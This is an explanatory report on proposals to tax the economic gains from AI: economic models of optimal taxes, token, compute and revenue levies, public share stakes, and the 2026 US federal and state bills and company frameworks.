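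If a basic income is meant to keep household spending in line with what the economy can produce, it has to grow as fast as the economy. A payment that starts at $1,000 a month would then cost about 10% of GDP however large GDP became, while federal revenue at today's tax rates would stay close to 18% of GDP. In that case, growth alone could never pay for it. The government would have to raise tax rates, find new things to tax or spend less on something else.

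## Which taxes could reach the gains from AI?

Large transfers would need new revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how the best source of that revenue would change over two stages of AI progress. In the first, wages shrink as a share of income but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so the main tax base would move from wages to consumption. In the second, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption, so the main tax base would move from consumption to capital.

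### While people still consume most of the output

Taxes on wages have a ceiling, because people work less as the rate rises. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that such taxes can raise as a share of output is:

labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people respond. If ε is 0.5, keeping 1% more of their pay leads people to work 0.5% more. Wage taxes could then raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. Governments in the United States collect about 25% of GDP in total. Wage taxes alone could in theory still raise that much with a labour share of 29%, but only at a tax rate of almost 88%, so in practice they would fall short well before the labour share dropped that low.

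A consumption tax reaches more than a wage tax does, because people also spend out of wealth. Someone who earns 100 and pays a 20% wage tax can buy goods worth 80. With a 25% tax on purchases instead, the same 100 also buys goods worth 80. But the purchase tax also cuts the buying power of existing savings by a fifth. A constant consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a wage tax plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. It doesn't reduce the reward for saving, since people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Raising all current US revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%.

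A tax on capital income reduces the reward for saving, and Korinek and Lockwood treat it only as a supplement to the consumption tax at this stage, worthwhile if evasion or administrative costs limit how high the consumption tax can go. Their model has no shortage of buyers, so whatever people save becomes useful investment. In a slump like Fornaro and Wolf's, extra saving makes matters worse. This weakens the case against taxing capital income but doesn't remove it, because the tax still discourages investment in that slump.

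The other base they favour is rent, meaning income above the minimum needed to get someone to supply something. A tax on unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of land. In an AI economy, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate might be similar. Monopoly profits are also rent. The danger is taxing something whose supply only looks fixed. Known deposits of a mineral are limited, for example, but companies find more if searching is profitable.

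The blog post *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* (2026) objects to taxing consumption while protecting AI capital. Taxing household spending seems an odd way to raise money if the aim is to sustain that spending. Korinek and Lockwood answer that the system as a whole is progressive because the government pays the revenue out in equal amounts. Rich people spend more, so they pay more tax than they get back.

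This is correct, but a consumption tax redistributes little of what it collects. By the estimates given earlier, the top tenth of Americans do 23% to 46% of household spending. They would pay 23 to 46 cents of each dollar collected and get 10 cents back, so only 13 to 36 cents would reach everyone else. A flat tax on all income would move about 40 cents. A flat tax on wealth would move about 51 cents from the top fifth, who own 71% of it. To move the 3% of GDP that workers needed in Fornaro and Wolf's slump, a consumption tax would have to take between 12% and 35% of everything households spend. It also wouldn't reach the income that owners save until they spend it, and that saving causes the shortfall in demand.

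In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but sees this as less of a break with the past than they do. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and US tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. He doubts that a universal basic income would help societies cope with mass displacement, and would rather subsidise work, including work that people find meaningful but nobody now pays for. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as social contact or political stability.

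### When AI absorbs the output

In the later stage, an AI entity owns all the capital. The entity could be an autonomous system, or stand for a few owners who already consume all they want and reinvest the rest, like the owners on Imas's island. Taxes on wages and consumption would then reach very little. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

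Each year in their model, the AI entity uses part of the output for its own purposes. The government takes a share τ of what is left and gives it to people to consume, and the remainder becomes next year's capital. People give consumption one year later a weight of β, which is slightly below 1, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. Working through the model's equations, their lifetime well-being depends on the tax rate through:

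ln τ + (β ÷ (1 − β)) × ln(1 − τ)

The first term is the benefit of a larger harvest now, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The sum is highest when τ = 1 − β. If people discount the future by about 4% a year, the best tax rate is 4%. More patient people would choose a lower rate. In this version, the best rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or what goals it pursues.

A 4% tax on capital takes more than 4% of the year's gain, because it applies to the capital as well as to what the capital earns. Suppose capital of 100 grows to 120 over a year, after the AI entity's own spending. The tax takes 4.8, which is 24% of the gain, and leaves 115.2 to reinvest.

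The result depends on how willing people are to give up consumption now for more later. If they are less willing, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, the best rate in this example rises to about 11%. People would receive 13.2 in the first year instead of 4.8, but the capital would grow by 7% a year instead of 15%. After about 14 years, they would receive less than under the 4% tax. The model also assumes that the AI entity reinvests the same share of its resources whatever the tax rate.

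Weinzierl sees little difficulty in taxing capital if people still control the AI. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, even though much of tax theory advises against it. He thinks they do so partly because such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, a benefit that could outweigh the investment they discourage. If people don't control the AI, he asks why it would allow anyone to tax it. The harvesting model does not address this question because it assumes that the government can collect.

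### Company profits and personal wealth

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general reforms such as a value-added tax or higher taxes on capital gains. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest choosing among such taxes by their purpose. A tax meant to discourage an activity should fall as close to that activity as possible, while one meant to redistribute gains should fall closer to profits or revenue.

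The corporate income tax can already reach the gains from AI, but only when companies make a profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are highly profitable, but together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Part of this came from deducting the cost of equipment early, which mostly postpones tax rather than cancelling it.

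That deduction is disputed. Since 2025, US law has permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of a machine in the year they buy it. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) argue in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, that this favours machines over people. A company that buys a $500,000 machine and pays it off over ten years can deduct the full cost at once, while a company that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years must spread the deduction over those years. At a 21% tax rate and 5% interest, the earlier deduction is worth roughly $20,000. They suggest spreading deductions over a machine's useful life and limiting the deduction for interest.

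Korinek and Lockwood describe a different design, a cash-flow tax, which keeps the immediate deduction for investment but removes the deduction for interest. A company deducts the cost of a machine when it pays for it, just as it does with wages. This tax also falls only on rents. Suppose the tax rate is 20%, the interest rate is 5%, and a company invests 100. The deduction saves it 20 in tax. If the investment returns 105 a year later, the government takes 21, which is worth the same as 20 a year earlier, so an ordinary return bears no tax. If the investment returns 150, the government takes 30, and the extra 9 is 20% of the 45 in rent. For this to work, the government must also pay companies when they make losses, which at present would mean paying the leading AI labs.

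A tax on excess profits is a cruder way to reach AI rent, since it applies only above a set rate of return. Its main weakness is that it can tax luck as if it were rent. Suppose ten AI ventures cost 100 each, nine fail and one returns 1,100, so investors earn 10% overall. If the government takes half of the winner's profit above a 10% return, investors get back only 605 of the 1,000 they put in, so they would not fund the next ten. Companies with several lines of business could also move profits out of the part that counts as AI. Faivre and Cen suggest requiring them to report AI profits separately or put their AI business in its own subsidiary, but companies would still have some freedom in choosing which costs to assign to AI.

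A wealth tax reaches owners whose companies make no taxable profit, because it is based on the value of their shares. Unlike an excess-profits tax, it weighs least on the most profitable investments. A 2% annual tax takes 40% of the return on an asset that earns 5%, but only 10% of the return on one that earns 20%. It also requires the government to value private companies every year. A tax on unrealised capital gains, which Wamhoff and colleagues describe, would instead apply to the rise in an asset's value. Owners would pay each year on listed shares and at sale on assets that are hard to value, with an added charge to cancel the benefit of the delay. Wamhoff and colleagues expect technical and legal obstacles to taxing investors this way, and recommend a stronger corporate tax as a backup.

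### Computing power and data centres

A levy on computing power falls on the hardware that AI needs. Korinek and Lockwood treat it as a tax on capital, so they would keep it mainly for the later stage. Used too early, it would discourage companies from building equipment that makes the whole economy more productive. In the later stage it might keep raising revenue, because the owners of physical capital end up with nearly all the income in the model of Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the levy would hit AI that makes workers more useful as well as AI that replaces them.

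Faivre and Cen compare three ways to tax AI computing. A tax on each paid request to an AI model is simple to bill but misses the computing used to train models. A sales tax on rented computing time covers training too, but a company can avoid it by building its own data centre. A charge on the electricity and water that data centres use covers all the computing inside, whoever owns the building. Utilities already meter most of this use, although Wamhoff and colleagues warn that some data centres generate their own power.

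A data centre can serve customers in other states or countries, so all these charges encourage companies to build elsewhere. An electricity charge also raises little money at ordinary rates. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, every 100 terawatt-hours of use would bring in $1 billion. The charge makes more sense as compensation for the strain on local grids than as a source of income for households.

### Taxing tokens

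AI companies bill many customers by the token, a small unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for taxing tokens in the country where the customer uses them. This would give revenue to countries without AI companies or data centres.

A token tax is difficult because a token is not a fixed quantity. Each company decides how its models split text into tokens, and the same sentence can produce different counts in different models or languages. Wamhoff and colleagues object that Congress would be taxing a measurement that the taxpayers control. Companies could also under-report their tokens. Many models generate hidden reasoning tokens that the customer never sees, and a company could secretly answer with a cheaper model than the one it bills for.

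Irwin and colleagues propose checks in three steps. Cloud providers, which run models for many AI companies, would compare reported token counts with their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the company's systems. Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable but concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps. Companies that run open models on their own machines would escape all three checks.

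Much of this trouble disappears if the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, as Irwin and colleagues define it. A 10% tax on a $1 bill is 10 cents however many tokens the bill covers. The government then needs to know only the company's sales, as with any sales tax. Counting tokens matters mainly for a fixed charge per token, or when a company provides AI without billing for it separately. Representative Greg Casar said in a *New York Times* interview, excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that his bill uses both tokens and revenue so that companies can't escape the tax by redefining one of them.

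Falling prices are another reason to prefer a percentage tax. The cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%, according to Bain consultancy analysts cited by Fortune (2026) in June. Total spending therefore rose to 2.75 times its earlier level, and revenue from a percentage tax would have risen equally. A fixed charge per token would have raised 5.5 times as much as before, but a charge that began at 3% of the price would have ended at 6%. Prices also differ between companies. In September, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's effective price at 48 cents, down 38% since the start of August, and Anthropic's at 90 cents, down 22%. A charge of 3 cents on the same quantity of tokens would be about 6% of OpenAI's price and 3% of Anthropic's. Lowering the charge as prices fell would keep it from becoming a larger share of the price, but would also give up revenue.

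Critics quoted in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief also object that a tax on American AI providers would help foreign ones. If the US taxed only companies based there, customers could buy the same service untaxed from abroad. A tax based on the customer's location would treat American and foreign providers alike. Many countries already collect value-added tax on foreign digital services this way, by making the seller add it at checkout. This tax would still miss companies that download a free Chinese model and run it privately. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a platform for managing company spending, use open-source or Chinese models, so little revenue would be lost this way at first. But a high tax would give other businesses a reason to switch.

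Korinek and Lockwood would also exempt purchases by businesses, in line with Diamond and Mirrlees's rule against taxing intermediate goods. In a shorter version for Brookings, they warn that the tax would otherwise cascade from one business to the next. Faivre and Cen, by contrast, consider taxing business use to replace the payroll tax that governments lose when software takes over a job. Exempting businesses would leave the purchases that replace workers untaxed. The tax would then apply only to personal chatbots and similar services, which an ordinary value-added tax would cover anyway.

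### Shares instead of cash

A government could also take payment in shares. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay by issuing new shares to a public fund. The tax would reach companies that make no profit, and could reach non-profit organisations that own AI businesses. It would also cover a company's worldwide activities, since a share is a claim on all of them.

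The tax would need a legal definition of an AI company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz would let the US Treasury write and update the definition. They also propose checking companies' tax returns against what the companies tell investors and customers. They also consider which kind of share the public should receive. Ordinary shares are simple to issue, but they give the public a stake in the company's other businesses too. Shares in a separate AI subsidiary would limit the stake to AI, but the parent company could move value out of the subsidiary. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to sue on the grounds that the tax takes private property without compensation.

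Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed fund would take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year, which would give every American about $1,000 in the first year. If dividends were too small to cover the payment, the fund would have to sell shares, so the money would not necessarily come from profits. Because the payment is a percentage of the fund's value, it would halve if share prices halved.

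Bearer-Friend and Polcz don't want the public to have a controlling stake, and a smaller stake would pay less. A 10% stake in the same companies would be worth $1.4 trillion and pay about $200 a person. Korinek and Lockwood like public ownership as a form of insurance, because the shares gain most if AI transforms the economy, which is when taxes on wages would be failing. A one-time levy on existing companies doesn't discourage investment they have already made, but investors in the next generation of companies would have reason to expect another levy.

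### How much money each could raise

The following figures assume that nobody changes their behaviour. They use a US population of 340 million.

| Measure | Raises in a year | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on 100 terawatt-hours | $1 billion | $3 |
| 3% levy on AI revenue of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $4 |
| Ending the five technology companies' 2025 tax breaks | $75 billion | $220 |
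| 3% levy on AI revenue of $5 trillion | $150 billion | $440 |
| 2% tax on AI companies' shares worth $14 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |
| 5% payout from a $7 trillion public fund | $350 billion | $1,000 |
| 5% tax on all household spending | $1.1 trillion | $3,100 |
| *Cost of $1,000 a month for every adult* | *$3.2 trillion* | *$9,500* |

The $50 billion is roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026. A 3% levy on it would raise less than $5 a year per resident. If AI revenue were a hundred times larger, the same levy would raise about $37 a month per household member, or under 5% of the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month. Funding the whole payment from that larger revenue would take a levy of about 65%. If revenue grew as fast as spending on tokens did in 2025, it would reach $5 trillion in four and a half years, but that is nearly a sixth of today's US GDP, and growth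 would probably slow well before then. Some of the revenue would come from customers abroad, whose governments might want to tax it themselves.

A levy on revenue is a poor way to tax AI rent because it ignores costs. A 3% levy would take 5% of the profit of a company that keeps 60% of its revenue as profit, but 30% of the profit of one that keeps 10%. A company that was already losing money would make a bigger loss. The levy would affect the companies with the strongest market power least, unless the government combined it with a tax on profits.

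A tax on AI companies' revenue may also miss most of the gains. If those companies compete hard, AI will be cheap, and the gains will go to the businesses that use it as higher profits or to their customers as lower prices. A bank that replaced $100 million of salaries with $5 million of AI services would pay $150,000 under a 3% levy on those services. If it kept the $95 million as profit and could not shelter any of it, the ordinary 21% corporate tax would take about $20 million.

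## What has been proposed, and how far has it got?

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed taxes on AI companies' shares and sales and on the power their data centres use, but Congress had enacted none of them. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Several states passed new technology taxes in 2026, but these fall on software, advertising and social media in general.

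### Half the shares of the largest AI companies

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve the stakes of its existing owners. If it later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the government the same number.

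Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes this as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The bill's definitions are much wider and include large data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robotics, so the tax would probably reach Nvidia and the big cloud companies too. A company with other businesses would first have to separate its AI business, then hand over half of that part only. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply 90 days after enactment, whatever the state of the job market.

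In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. The payment would be yearly, although Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), gives it as monthly. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would use 58% of the fund in the first year.

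The fund may not have $350 billion to pay out. The bill bars payments that would force the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That is 14 times OpenAI's annual revenue. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). No one would have a right to the money, either. The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, but Congress would still have to vote for the spending and could choose health care or housing over cash.

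The $7 trillion figure also depends on share prices staying where they were. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the commission would vote the public's shares and send representatives to company boards. The bill allows those representatives to put worker welfare or public safety ahead of a company's financial interests. Sanders wants them to be able to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. If they did, they might protect wages but reduce the profits that fund the payments.

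Sanders's bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) records no later action. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But the general idea of a public stake has support in the White House. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss government stakes, under which "the American public essentially becomes a partner".

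### A tax on AI sales to pay for jobs

Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 6 August. It would tax what AI companies sell rather than their owners, and pay for jobs rather than cash payments.

According to PolicyRisk's summary, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would require a company that develops or sells access to a large AI model to pay, each year, either 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is larger. The revenue would include some transactions with affiliated companies. The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, so a company that charges ordinary prices would pay 3% of its AI revenue. The token amount would matter mainly for companies that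 give AI away or bundle it with something else. For example, a company that processed tokens worth $10 billion but earned only $4 billion from AI would owe $200 million on the tokens instead of $120 million on the revenue.

The tax would begin one year after enactment. Its rates would stay at 2% and 3% while unemployment was 5% or lower, and would rise if it went higher. The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which adds to the headline count people who have given up looking for work because they believe there is none for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the headline rate, which is now 4.0%, so the lowest tax rates would apply today. U-4 would count some of the displaced workers that the headline rate misses, but not those who retire early or go back to college. The tax rates would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI.

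Casar told the *New York Times*, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the tax "starts out quite low" and rises if AI causes large job losses. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly argues in the announcement from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), that the tax will raise little if the industry is wrong about replacing millions of workers.

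The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, named to recall the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance similar to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training.

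At the starting rates, the programme would be small. A 3% levy on OpenAI's current revenue would raise $1.5 billion. If each job cost $75,000 with benefits, that would pay for 20,000 jobs, or about a tenth of the AI layoffs in Goldman Sachs' count. Casar also wants the tax to slow job losses, but 3% would hardly deter a firm from replacing workers with AI that costs a twentieth of their salaries.

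The bill's supporters include two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the public employees' union AFSCME, and Ramzanali, who catalogued the 34 ways to tax AI. The bill has three cosponsors, all Democrats, and the House has sent it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee.

### Warren's plan and other federal proposals

Senator Elizabeth Warren made the broadest proposal in an article for *Time* magazine in May 2026. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists its three taxes: an excise tax on data centres' energy use, a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax. Warren would spend the money on health care, education and a jobs guarantee. She also wants to "bolster unemployment insurance to keep families afloat", as quoted by Common Dreams.

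A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 per US resident, and would spend it on public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and cleaning up hazardous waste. If Warren's energy tax had a similar rate, her other two taxes would have to raise nearly all the money for her plan.

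Some other Democrats would start by ending tax breaks for data centres. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, published a draft in August that would stop data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment at once and tax their operators' gross receipts. He wants to give priority to people harmed by AI's economic effects, and planned a fuller draft for the autumn. Senator Mark Warner has also proposed ending the immediate deduction. His *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would create a temporary fund for workers with money from AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". Senator Mark Kelly's "AI Horizon Fund" would take contributions from AI companies, but he hasn't decided whether these would be a tax.

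Senator Brian Schatz proposed the clearest trigger, a rule in law that starts a measure when an indicator passes a set level. Kumaresan (2026) reports in *AI Tax Coming* that one of Schatz's two draft bills would start "an automatic, whole of government response" once unemployment had been above 5.5% for two quarters in a row. The other would tax AI companies' revenue and help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs. Under Schatz's trigger, help would begin at least six months after unemployment first passed 5.5%. Casar's bill would build up its programme in advance, but the programme would be too small to matter much until the rates rose.

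The proposals with sponsors from both parties don't tax anyone. Osmonbekov describes a Senate bill that would improve tracking of AI-related layoffs and study rapid retraining. A House bill would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend teaching employees to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Voters may be more willing than their representatives to tax the industry. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, though the poll came from a political group, Project 270.

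### What the states have done

State lawmakers introduced 80 bills to tax digital goods and services in 2026, and governors signed 12 of them, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. Utah and Illinois now tax targeted advertising. Illinois also charges social media platforms 10 to 50 cents per user per month, and that charge has led to legal challenges.

California's new law probably matters most for AI. Signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 June, it extends sales tax to ready-made software, including products used over the internet (EY, *California governor signs budget trailer bill taxing digital software*, 2026). On an ordinary reading, this covers a paid chatbot subscription, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that key questions about cloud-based and bundled products remain open. The Next Web's *California will tax downloaded software for the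 first time* (2026) puts the revenue at $900 million a year for the state and $1.1 billion for local governments, or about $50 per Californian. The money will go to ordinary budgets, with none reserved for displaced workers.

Bills that tax employers for replacing people have made little progress, as MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* also notes. New York has two, both of which were in committee in January 2026. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S01854* (2025) describes a surcharge of 2% of business income on certain corporations that use AI or data mining, or that have displaced more than a set number of employees with AI. The other, a proposed "robot tax act", is closer to the automation tax that Falk and Tsoukalas recommend. As BillTrack50 (2025) summarises it, a company that replaced a worker with technology would pay a surcharge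 equal to the taxes and fees paid on that job in its last year, such as state income tax and unemployment insurance. These are usually a small part of a year's pay, so the surcharge would be far below the 30% of the wage in Falk and Tsoukalas's worked example.

States have been more willing to collect information. Connecticut has ordered a study of AI's effects on its workforce. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would make employers report each year how AI affects their hiring, layoffs and hours. The bill was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature when the National Law Review (2026) reported on it. A New Jersey proposal would help workers directly by giving them 90 days' notice of large AI layoffs and 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefit.

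### What AI companies have asked for

Anthropic has published the most detailed plan of any AI company. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic 2026) has three tiers, which depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

At around 5% unemployment, the government would give Americans investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. It would also offer wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. If the insurance covered half the loss, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites US evidence that such insurance can pay for itself by getting people back to work sooner, but also less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Companies that adopt AI and move their employees into new roles would receive tax credits for several years.

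At around 10% unemployment, jobless benefits would automatically last longer, and people who had exhausted them would receive monthly payments. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the pace of displacement, provided they applied to every firm. The third tier, for unemployment above its historical peaks, is the only one that lists a universal basic income and new taxes to fund it, including levies on tokens, computing power or AI revenue. Anthropic describes these as candidates for research and writes, "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario."

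Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) at the same time. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he called on governments to tax AI companies to fund a basic income, but the passages Roll Call quotes are more conditional. Amodei wrote that if displacement turned out to be large and permanently reduced demand for labour, long-term income support would probably be necessary, and taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. His requests for wage insurance and for retention incentives, which reward employers for avoiding layoffs, don't depend on that outcome.

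OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes on automated labour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed public ownership with Sanders, but said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

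These companies have a commercial interest in which policies governments choose. Taxpayers would fund retention credits, which would go to businesses that buy AI. A higher corporate income tax would cost OpenAI and Anthropic nothing while they make losses, whereas Casar's tax would apply to their sales immediately. Anthropic's framework includes levies that would fall on its own revenue, but places them in a tier that the United States has never reached. Amodei has been open about the self-interest involved, arguing in January that billionaires who refuse to support a good version of such taxes will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered *Fortune*'s questions about whether they support the taxes and public stakes now before Congress.

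Some business leaders outside those companies have been more specific. Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots because he says the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm was willing to pay a 10% tax on tokens, more than three times Casar's starting rate on revenue.

### The case against

Republican legislators mostly object that a tax would drive the industry to other countries. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," said Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus. He would rather have decisions about AI made in America than in China. But another Republican, Senator Josh Hawley, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

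Several conservative groups want to forbid such taxes in advance. ALEC, an organisation of conservative state legislators, has written a model state law called *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*. It would ban taxes on computing power and special tax treatment of AI subscriptions or AI income, on the grounds that they distort markets and stifle innovation. The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity recommends the model law in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026). A tax on all software, like California's, would be more likely to survive such a ban than a tax on AI tokens.

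Other critics consider the measures premature. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized", which fairly describes the national figures. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, doubts that AI will displace workers faster than the country can handle. Even if it does, he sees no need for a special tax: "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them." But he thinks Congress won't raise capital gains taxes, and Bloomberg Government describes a new US consumption tax as politically unpopular, so taxes on income and consumption may be no easier to enact than a special tax on AI.

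Some economists who favour taxing capital more heavily are sceptical of a tax on AI. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing among taxes before deciding what they want a tax to achieve. They expect a tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope, and they favour changing how the government taxes capital in general.

There is more agreement about subsidies. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes blocking data centres but would begin by "nixing all the subsidies", because he expects companies to build them anyway. The Tax Foundation, however, defends the deduction for equipment as neutral treatment of investment. It warns that removing the deduction for data centres alone could drive them abroad, and prefers to tax the profits.

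### Outside the United States

Proposals in other countries have been vaguer. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 for taxing AI across Europe but admitted that he didn't know how. About 170 countries, though not the United States, levy a value-added tax, and Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation suggests extending it to digital services that it doesn't yet cover instead of creating a new tax on AI.

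### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | Funding | Size | Starting condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders' public fund | Half the shares of large AI companies | About $1,030 per person a year, if dividends allow | 90 days after enactment | In Senate committee |
| Casar's jobs programme | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | $1.5 billion a year per $50 billion of revenue | One year after enactment; rates rise if U-4 unemployment exceeds 5% | In House committees |
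| Warren's plan | Taxes on data-centre energy, wealth and corporations | Health care, education, jobs guarantee | None tied to unemployment | Magazine article, May 2026 |
| Salinas's electricity tax | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion a year | None tied to unemployment | Introduced in the House |
| Schatz's automatic response | Separate draft tax on AI revenue | Not set | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Drafts reported in March 2026 |
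| Anthropic's framework | Public money, with new taxes only in the last tier | Not set | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above past peaks | Company proposal |
| New York surcharge | 2% of business income | Not set | Use of AI or data mining, or displacement above a threshold | In committee |
| California software tax | Sales tax on software | $2 billion a year | None | Signed in June 2026 |

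## Why would governments act late?

Every policy takes effect some time after the need for it arises. This policy lag has three parts: officials have to recognise the problem, legislators have to decide what to do, and agencies have to carry out the decision. Citrini's memo assumed that politics would be too slow for AI, but whether it is depends on how fast AI displaces workers.

Suppose workers spend 90% of each unit of income, owners spend 30%, and the labour share falls by one percentage point a year. The gap in household spending then grows by 0.6% of output each year. If the three parts of the lag add up to four years, the gap reaches 2.4% of output by the time the first payment arrives. It would be 7.2% if the labour share fell by three points a year, and a hardly noticeable 0.24% if it fell by a tenth of a point a year.

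### Recognising the problem

The monthly job count is one of the quickest official measures, but it is too imprecise to show AI's effect so far. Its sampling error is more than 100,000 jobs in either direction, about ten times the 11,000 jobs a month that Goldman Sachs estimates AI is removing. Later corrections can be larger. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted employment in March of that year by 911,000, more than four times all the AI layoffs Goldman has counted since 2023. Figures on how income is distributed arrive even later.

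Even accurate figures would not show whether AI or an ordinary recession was causing the job losses, because both raise unemployment and make it harder for young people to find work. The two may also happen at the same time. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that routine jobs in the United States disappeared mostly during recessions and did not return afterward. If AI follows this pattern, the first large wave of job losses it causes will look like a normal recession, and officials will not know otherwise until the economy recovers and the jobs don't return.

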